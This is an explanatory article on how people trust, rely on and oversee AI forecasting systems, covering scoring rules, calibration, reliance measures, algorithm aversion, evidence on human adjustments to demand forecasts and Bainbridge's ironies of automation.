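# Trust and Oversight in the Human Use of AI Forecasting Systems

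## What it means to trust, rely on and oversee an AI forecast

AI forecasting systems are computer programs that estimate what will happen, or how likely it is, so that a person or an organisation can act on the estimate. Most of them learn their method from large collections of past cases, which makes it hard for a user to follow the whole calculation. The user must also decide how far to rely on the estimate before anyone can check it against the outcome. Psychologists and engineers have studied decisions of this sort since the 1970s, at first with autopilots and plant controllers, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from that work.

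The systems include AI agents that forecast world events, learned weather models and software that forecasts demand. An AI agent is a language model that can search for information and work through several steps on its own. It receives a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and gives a probability. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains such agents, the agent also receives the exact criteria for settling the question and a date to treat as today. Learned weather models infer from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to develop, whereas conventional models solve the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. Demand forecasts estimate sales. For example, a supermarket chain's software may forecast that one shop will sell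 140 loaves on Saturday, and a planner orders bread accordingly.

Other systems produce risk scores, which rank people or cases by the chance of a bad outcome. Courts in parts of the United States use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be re-arrested. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed members of the British public a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a patch of skin was to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. That score concerns a present condition rather than a future one, but the person reading it must still decide whether to rely on it before learning the answer.

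### Probabilities and how to score them

A single probability is hard to prove wrong. If a system gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the 70% may still have been right. Evaluating the system's probabilities requires many forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

Suppose a system gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The system's score is their mean, 0.49 / 3, or about 0.163, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses as its reference point the average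 score from drawing probabilities at random between 0 and 1, which is about 0.333.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the true probability. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the last term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Under such a rule, exaggerating and hedging towards 50% both worsen the expected score.

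Scores from different sets of questions are difficult to compare because some questions are harder than others. It helps to compare each score with a baseline on the same questions. In *rTaste* (2026), AI research agents scored 0.192 when forecasting the outcomes of experiments they had designed themselves. A baseline that forecast each experiment from the rate of such outcomes in the rest of the set scored 0.240.

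Forecasts are *well calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Current models err in both directions. In *rTaste*, GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. A risk score may not be a probability. A melanoma score of 80 out of 100 can be read as an 80% chance of melanoma only if someone has checked that about 80% of cases with that score are melanoma.

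Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 31 of 100 days are wet, a forecaster who gives a 31% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic. A second forecaster gives 80% on 30 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 70, 7 of which are wet. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.111 compared with 0.214, because they can tell wet days from dry ones, an ability statisticians call *resolution*.

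*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the system's real accuracy. It describes the user rather than the forecast, so a user can have calibrated trust in a badly calibrated forecast, for example by knowing that the system is overconfident and treating its 90% as 75%. A shop manager who ignores an excellent sales forecast after one bad weekend trusts it too little.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

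The standard definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated equipment. They define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is how the person then behaves. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

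Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may lack the time to engage it, or may decide that setting it up is not worth the effort. People also rely on advisers they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A manager who sees staff following a forecast therefore cannot conclude that they trust it.

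Some researchers place trust closer to action. The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) adopt that definition in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* and define reliance as acting on advice. Their experiment illustrates why vulnerability belongs in the definition of trust. They asked 121 people to choose among AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas and then for related tasks. Participants turned down every adviser in 12% of choices when they would only consult one, but in 38% when they would hand over more control by letting one of the same advisers act on their behalf.

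*Trustworthiness*, by contrast, belongs to the system. Ventura and colleagues use the word for properties such as competence and reliability, which a system has or lacks regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Lee and See group the evidence about it into three categories: performance (what the system has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A demand forecast with a good record in ordinary weeks may not deserve trust in the week of a festival, because nobody designed it for that, and a user who looks only at the record will miss this.

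Lee and See name three aspects of how well trust matches trustworthiness. *Calibration* is the overall match; they call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short distrust. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether the user trusts the right part of the system at the right moment. Ventura and colleagues' materials include a good test of specificity. Next to the melanoma score they printed a reliability score, which indicated how closely the image resembled those in the system's training data. In one case the melanoma score was 98 and the reliability score was 11. A user with one fixed opinion of the system cannot treat that case differently from the rest.

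People's beliefs about a system's accuracy can also change when its accuracy does not. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people give feedback on a simulated system that marked objects in images. Participants came to see it as less accurate over time. With a system that sorted texts by topic, participants thought accuracy was rising. The researchers had held accuracy constant in both cases. Perceived accuracy is not quite the same as trust, but it is the step just before trust in the chain from belief to behaviour.

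### Relying too much and too little

The terms for misplaced reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people still working in it, which encourages both misuse and disuse.

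Lee and See give examples of harm from trusting automation too much or too little. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after a fault in the automated navigation system, until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

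Disuse is sometimes reasonable. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which are common when designers don't account for the rarity of what they want to detect. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a condition, and a warning system detects every case but also goes off for 1% of patients without it. For every 1,000 patients, it gives 1 true alarm and about 10 false ones. A nurse who starts to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will eventually miss a patient who needs help.

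Schemmer and colleagues define reliance errors on AI advice case by case. *Over-reliance* occurs when a person who was right adopts wrong advice, and *under-reliance* occurs when a person who was wrong rejects correct advice. These definitions work well for questions with a definite answer, but applying them to probabilities needs care because knowing the outcome can distort the judgment. If a farmer leaves hay in the field on a 95% chance of dry weather and loses it to a shower, the loss does not show that the farmer relied too much on the forecast. The farmer's reliance should be judged by whether following such forecasts was the better policy, given what the farmer could have known that morning.

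### Oversight and the work it takes

Reliance concerns one person's use of one forecast, while *human oversight* is the job of monitoring a system and stepping in when it errs, to limit harm. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight in roughly these terms in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, and add that it usually takes place while the system is running. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Under Articles 14 and 26, the organisation that deploys such a system must give the task to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and those people must be able to stop the system or override its output.

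A person assigned to oversee an AI forecast can still be ineffective. Langer and colleagues list four requirements for effective oversight: access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A planner who sees the bread forecast but doesn't know about a street festival is missing a relevant fact. If the planner's corrections wait at head office until Monday, they can't change what happens before then.

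Even an overseer with all of these has limited time. *Oversight workload* is the time and mental effort a person needs to check a system. Time is the simplest measure. A planner who receives 400 demand forecasts each morning and spends 30 seconds on each needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to check them all. But a short checking time may mean either that the check was easy or that the planner skipped it.

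Researchers measure effort with questionnaires, the best known of which is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and performance. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher ratings mean a heavier load or, for performance, a poorer result. The original procedure weights the six ratings by their importance to the task, but many researchers just take the mean. The mean can understate the load of desk work, such as checking a forecast, because physical demand is low. For example, ratings of 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 70 for time pressure, 65 for effort, 40 for frustration and 35 for performance average 50, but they average 58 if physical demand is left out.

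A more indirect method is to give people a second task while they check the forecasts, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. Slower presses mean that the checking is taking up more of their mental capacity. However, the second task also adds to their mental load. None of these measures is yet routine in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and only 5 of them included ratings of mental demand.

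### Measuring reliance

When the forecast is a quantity, a common measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's forecast − first estimate)

If the planner first expects to sell 100 loaves, sees the system's forecast of 140 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 30 / 40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the planner ignored the forecast, and a value of 1 means that the planner adopted it. The measure does not depend on whether 140 was a good forecast. Averages can also be hard to interpret, because a mean of 0.5 across ten planners may come from ten who each went halfway, or from five who ignored the system and five who copied it.

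The formula requires a first estimate, so experimenters have people answer once, see the advice and answer again. Twenty of the 22 papers reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used this two-step procedure. It is good for measurement but somewhat artificial, because outside the laboratory many people see the system's forecast before they have formed a view. Making people commit to an answer first can also itself reduce over-reliance.

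For yes/no forecasts the same procedure allows a finer analysis. Consider 100 of them. The person answers, then sees the AI's answer, then decides.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer right | 45 | 10 |
| Person's first answer wrong | 40 | 5 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree in the 45 cases where both are right and in the 5 where both are wrong. We assume that the person keeps the shared answer in those 50 cases, so the person's answer can change only in the 50 where they disagree. In the 40 cases where only the AI is right, the person switches to the AI's answer 30 times. In the 10 where only the person is right, the person keeps the first answer 4 times and switches 6 times.

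Schemmer and colleagues describe such behaviour with two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, or more plainly, *correct switching* and *correct holding*. The table below adds two cruder measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define them in *Knowing About Knowing*.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching | 30 of 40 | 75% |
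| Correct holding | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Switch fraction (switches among disagreements) | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| Agreement fraction (final answers that match the AI's) | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| Person alone | 45 + 10 | 55 right |
| AI alone | 45 + 40 | 85 right |
| Person with AI | 45 + 30 + 4 | 79 right |

The AI's help raised the person's score from 55 to 79, but the AI alone would have scored 85. The person's overrides account for the difference. The person went against the AI 14 times and was right in only 4 of them, and overrides raise the score only if more than half are right. Even if the person had held correctly in all 10 cases, the pair would only have matched the AI's 85. With holding left at 40%, the pair would have beaten the AI alone only if correct switching exceeded 90%.

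The person's judgement of when to switch did help, but far too little. Someone who followed the AI in a random 72% of disagreements would expect 76.6 right answers overall, two or three fewer than the person got.

This person accepted 60% of the AI's bad forecasts and rejected only 25% of its good ones, which suggests over-reliance. But the person also rejected more good forecasts (10) than they accepted bad ones (6), which suggests under-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, regard such contradictions as a defect of the case-by-case definition. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, here 36 / 50 or 72%, and compare it with the level that a rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. If nothing in the cases shows who is right, a rational decision-maker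 would always follow the AI, because it is right in 40 of the 50 disagreements, so 72% is under-reliance by this standard.

Their framework also distinguishes following the AI at the wrong rate from following it on the wrong occasions. A flawless judge, who always knew which party was right, would follow the AI in 40 disagreements and score 95. If the same judge followed it in only 36, the person's own rate, the judge would reject four correct forecasts and score 91. Of the 16 points between 95 and the person's 79, then, 4 are lost by relying on the AI too seldom (*reliance loss*) and 12 by choosing the wrong occasions (*discrimination loss*). With realistic information, the best attainable score would be lower than 95. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling people the AI's accuracy may correct the rate, but it will not help them spot the 10 cases where the AI is wrong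 and they are right.

Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and AI together outperform each of them alone. Even a user who rightly concluded that the AI's errors were undetectable, and so always followed it, would fail this test, because the pair would only match the AI. The test makes sense as a definition of complementarity between person and AI, but it is too strict for judging an individual user.

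Results from real studies vary widely. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was, by design, wrong on half of the reviews. Among those who received the advice without explanations, correct switching was about 30% and correct holding about 72%, nearly the reverse of the worked example. These people trusted their own judgment, and they had some reason to, given how often the AI was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in about 40% of trials. The results of both studies depend on the task and on how often the adviser was wrong, so they don't describe how people treat AI in general.

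### The dispute over measuring trust

Many studies ask people how they feel, despite all these ways to measure what they do. Raees and Papangelis object to this practice. People can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them, and their rating doesn't show whether they would notice its errors. The behavioural measures have problems too. The papers in the review use competing definitions of appropriate reliance, and 20 of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise.

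In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance, measured by a trust questionnaire, correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation. It therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. The rating is a weak but still informative guide to behaviour, and noise in either measure would make the link look weaker than it is. It is also unclear what people have in mind when they give a rating. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, and the participants struggled to tell the three apart.

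Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that behavioural studies measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with the AI. An experiment that uses one count for both cannot show whether better-calibrated trust leads to better reliance, which most efforts to calibrate trust assume.

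Their larger objection is that calibration presupposes a known right answer. They describe a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter, gets caught in a storm without shelter, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker had needed to think about something other than distance. The objection is weaker than usual for forecasting systems, because people eventually find out whether the storm arrived or the loaves sold. But it still applies fully when someone has to decide how to act on a forecast. A user can trust a forecast of a 30% chance of flooding exactly as much as it deserves and still not know whether to evacuate.

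Researchers also disagree about what people should do with AI forecasts. Some think people should follow accurate forecasts more closely. In the example of 100 forecasts above, they would point to the 10 good answers that the person rejected, perhaps out of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Others think people already follow automated advice too readily. They would point to the 6 correct answers that the person gave up, which fits *automation bias*, the tendency to accept such advice instead of looking for evidence. A more hopeful group thinks people and AI forecast best together, since the person began with 10 right answers that the AI did not have. A fourth group thinks human oversight is limited and must be rationed, with people checking only the few forecasts that merit attention instead of all 100.

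## The view that people should follow accurate forecasts more closely

Some people argue that users should leave good forecasts alone, because formulas and models usually predict better than the people who correct them, so most overrides make forecasts less accurate. They add that users override forecasts anyway because users judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than their own. The evidence that formulas predict better goes back almost a century and is very consistent, while the evidence about why people reject them is newer and more mixed.

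### Clinical against statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of this debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same case gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the rule did at least as well as the professionals in every one. (Meehl had scored one study for the professionals, but a later correction made it a tie.)

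Many of the rules were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. They had test results, personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the student's school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

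Grove, Zald and colleagues later gathered 136 such studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the professionals. The eight had nothing obvious in common that would show where to prefer a professional. The professionals' experience and training made little difference to the results. On average, the formulas had an advantage of about 10%.

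An advantage of 10% is modest, and nearly half of the studies were ties. But in most of the studies the professionals had all the information the formula used and more, so even a tie suggests that they used the extra information poorly. Grove and Meehl also point out that a formula is usually cheaper.

These studies have a more serious limitation as evidence about overrides, because they compare a professional working alone with a formula working alone. In an override, the person sees the system's forecast and changes it only in some cases. Someone who forecasts less accurately than the formula overall might still pick the right cases to change. Researchers need records of real overrides and their results to find out.

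### Which adjustments to sales forecasts help

Companies that make and sell goods produce such records routinely. Software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales. Planners then review the figures, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales and marketing, and change the ones they think are wrong. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a retailer and three manufacturers of medicines, food and household products. On average, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

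That average, which seems to count against the view, combines kinds of adjustment that differ greatly. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper from the same project, separates upward from downward adjustments. The table gives the error as a percentage of actual sales. An adjustment went the wrong way if, for example, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high.

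| Adjustments | Number | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Went the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

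Downward adjustments helped everywhere, but upward ones raised the mean error. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) blame optimism. They suggest that planners overestimate the effect of a promotion or price cut, partly because their colleagues in sales and marketing are enthusiastic about it. They also found evidence against another explanation, that planners were right about the promotion but wrong about the month. If so, one adjustment in the wrong direction should rarely have followed another. But when manufacturers' planners followed such a mistake with an upward adjustment, the new one also went the wrong way 43% of the time.

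The contrast between upward and downward adjustments is real but somewhat exaggerated. Percentage errors penalise forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. A forecast of 200 when sales are 100 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 100 when sales are 200 has an error of 50%. The manufacturers' median error also fell slightly after upward adjustments, so a minority of very bad adjustments caused most of the loss of accuracy. The retailer's figures are a poor test, because its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold. If the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 to avoid running out, and the researchers would count the extra 50 as error.

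The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 74% of their relatively large upward changes, compared with 55% of their small ones. Fildes and Goodwin think planners risk a large change only when they have a good reason, but make many small ones just to show that they are doing their job. These small changes take up time even when they do no harm. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

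Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward adjustments would have increased the gain to over 20 points. The comparison is misleading because the first figure is an average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, while the second applies only to the 3,392 that planners lowered. Averaged over all 7,405, the gain under a ban would have been about 9 points, still more than double what the planners achieved, though the median upward-adjusted forecast would have been slightly less accurate.

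### Losing faith in an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known explanation for people's reluctance to use good forecasts comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They and a statistical model used the same application details to forecast how real past students had ranked among their classmates.

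Before the paid part of the experiment, one group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and how each student had done. Another group made its own 15 forecasts and saw the results. A third group did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual result earned $1. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

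People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost double the model's. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts, and for 610 of them (82%) the model was more accurate in the practice stage. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

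It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. A bonus of $1.78 means that its forecasts came within 5 percentiles of the correct answer fewer than two times in ten. The researchers had also introduced it as a sophisticated model, so people may have expected more. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen it perform. Their mistake was not judging themselves by the same standard. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human forecasts.

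Professional planners may judge a system even more harshly if they think of it as AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger adjustments to poor forecasts from AI than to equally poor ones from a traditional model. The researchers attribute this to people expecting more of AI and being more disappointed when it fails.

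The experiments are better evidence that the label has an effect, because at the retailer the system changed along with its name. And a larger adjustment makes a forecast less accurate only if it goes too far. The planners behaved more sensibly than the word "aversion" implies. They generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they made smaller adjustments as the system improved.

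### Why other experiments find the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, challenge the idea that people prefer human judgment. In six experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they did not know how the algorithm worked.

The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecasts. They preferred the human forecasts only after they had seen the model's errors. People can therefore appreciate an algorithm at first and turn against it with experience.

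Experience doesn't always have this effect. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a selective survey of economic experiments, describes work by Filiz and colleagues (2021) in which experience and feedback made people more willing to use a forecasting algorithm, as they learned how its performance compared with their own. Some of Dietvorst's participants could make the same comparison, but only over 10 or 15 forecasts, which may be too few to overcome the impression left by a few bad misses.

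It also matters whose judgment the algorithm would replace. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from another person and found that people gave too little weight to advice in general. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer their own opinion to both. Dietvorst and colleagues also saw signs of this, as people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant's forecasts than over their own. In Irlenbusch's survey, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2026) find that managers often keep hiring decisions from a better algorithm because they overestimate their own skill, and that they delegate more after feedback on their own errors. Ivanova-Stenzel (2025) finds that people are reluctant to delegate even to a human agent demonstrably better than themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be a wish to stay in control.

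Expertise makes people less willing to follow an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. Allen and Choudhury (2022) argue that experienced workers resist algorithms partly because they feel more accountable for the results of accepting bad advice. That concern is reasonable for the worker, even if it makes the employer's results less accurate. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial that directly tests the effect of accountability. Participants forecast demand with an AI tool, and the researchers vary whether the participant or a separate analytics team is responsible for the tool's errors. The trial runs until December 2027.

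These differences do little to weaken the case for following forecasts more closely, at least for professionals. A demand planner has seen the software fail many times, has their own opinion, knows the products and has to answer for the result, and researchers find the most resistance to forecasts under these conditions. Logg and colleagues' experiments with lay people are a better guide to how someone treats an unfamiliar app.

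### Rules for overriding a forecast

On this view, an organisation would restrict when staff may override a forecast, require a written reason each time, and score overrides by the same standard as the forecasts they replace. An experiment in Irlenbusch's survey supports going further. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI for screening teachers in Ghana and found that full automation did better than giving human evaluators AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and returned to their own ways of grading.

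But people who cannot change a forecast may refuse to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to estimate how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test. They offered participants a model's forecasts and told them these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the forecasts unchanged or do without them, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Those who chose it moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average, and the group that could adjust forecasts was more accurate than the group that could not. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to how many people chose the model.

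This remedy fits badly with what Fildes and colleagues found in companies, because a cap on the size of adjustments allows the small changes that waste planners' time and blocks the large ones that tend to help. The cap worked in the experiment partly because participants had no information that the model lacked, so they had little to gain from large changes. Where staff do have such information, it makes more sense to discourage small adjustments and allow large ones that come with a good reason.

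Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every adjustment and reviewing large errors without assigning blame. In their survey of forecasters, 69% said that their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Having to write down a reason makes planners consider whether they have one, and the records let the company learn which kinds of reason turn out to be good.

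Scoring an override requires the software's original forecast, the planner's revised forecast and the actual sales. Fildes and colleagues measure the change in error as a share of sales:

change in error = (|revised forecast − sales| − |original forecast − sales|) / sales

Suppose the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650 and the company sells 580. The override increases the error from 20 units to 70, a difference of 50 units, or about 9% of sales. One result like this could be bad luck. Over a few hundred overrides, the company can see whether a planner's changes help, and whether changes made for promotions do better than changes made for the weather.

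The evidence for such rules is mostly indirect. The figures from the four companies show which past adjustments helped, but planners might behave differently under a rule. If the company accepted only large changes, for example, some planners would turn small changes into large ones. Feedback may not be enough either. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

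### When the person knows something the model does not

The view is weakest when a person has decisive information that the model lacks. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that the person has just broken a leg. The clinician should overrule the formula. Meehl replied that mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg, so they should rarely depart from a valid formula.

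The danger is that people will see a broken leg, a decisive fact the model lacks, where there is none. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes/no forecasts. A person overrides it 20 times because of a real broken leg and corrects 20 errors, but also overrides it on hunches that are unrelated to the outcome. On average, ten of these hunch-based overrides spoil eight correct forecasts and fix two wrong ones, a net loss of six. After about 33 of them, the person has cancelled the benefit of the 20 good overrides. If the model is right 95% of the time, about 22 are enough. Overriding on hunches therefore does more harm as forecasting systems improve, and in some fields AI already matches the best human forecasters.

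How often broken legs occur depends on the work. They may be rare in a psychiatric clinic, but planners often learn about a cancelled promotion or a lost customer before it shows up in the sales data. The manufacturers' downward adjustments reduced the mean error from 46.9% to 26.6%, so the planners probably had information that the software lacked. Irlenbusch describes research by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad algorithmic recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information for questioning the advice. McKinley and colleagues similarly say that planners should step in only when they have information about a special event that the system lacks, such as a strike at a supplier.

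Software is also beginning to take over some of these corrections. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the travel company Trip.com in which an AI agent revises a standard forecast. The agent looks up holidays and comparable periods in earlier years, changes the figures for particular dates, and records the evidence for each change. On one Chinese air route during the Spring Festival of 2026, the original forecast of daily ticket sales had a mean error of 263%, because it projected ordinary demand for a holiday period when sales collapsed. The agent's revisions reduced the error to 33%. This result covers one holiday on one route, and the researchers did not compare the agent with a human planner. The agent could look up the holiday dates and what had happened the year before, but a planner still has a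 reason to override a forecast when they learn something that isn't in such records, such as a phone call reporting that a supplier's staff have walked out.

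## The view that people already follow automated advice too readily

Some researchers see uncritical acceptance of automated advice as the greater danger. They expect it to grow as systems improve, because a system that is seldom wrong gives people little reason to check it and little practice in judging for themselves. For example, a planner who hears of a strike at a supplier can correct the forecast only if they are still paying attention to it and still know how a strike affects sales, and these researchers think automation undermines both conditions. Many experiments show people accepting wrong advice, but far fewer show people losing a skill.

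### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this view in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify, which tend to be the easy ones. The operator keeps the parts that engineers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

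The operator then loses practice. Experienced operators move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and then overcorrect. A once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens.

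Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no such time. Watching the screen more carefully is not a realistic solution, because even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

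When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the work demands more skill than usual from someone whose skills have declined for lack of practice. Better automation makes practice rarer, and Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

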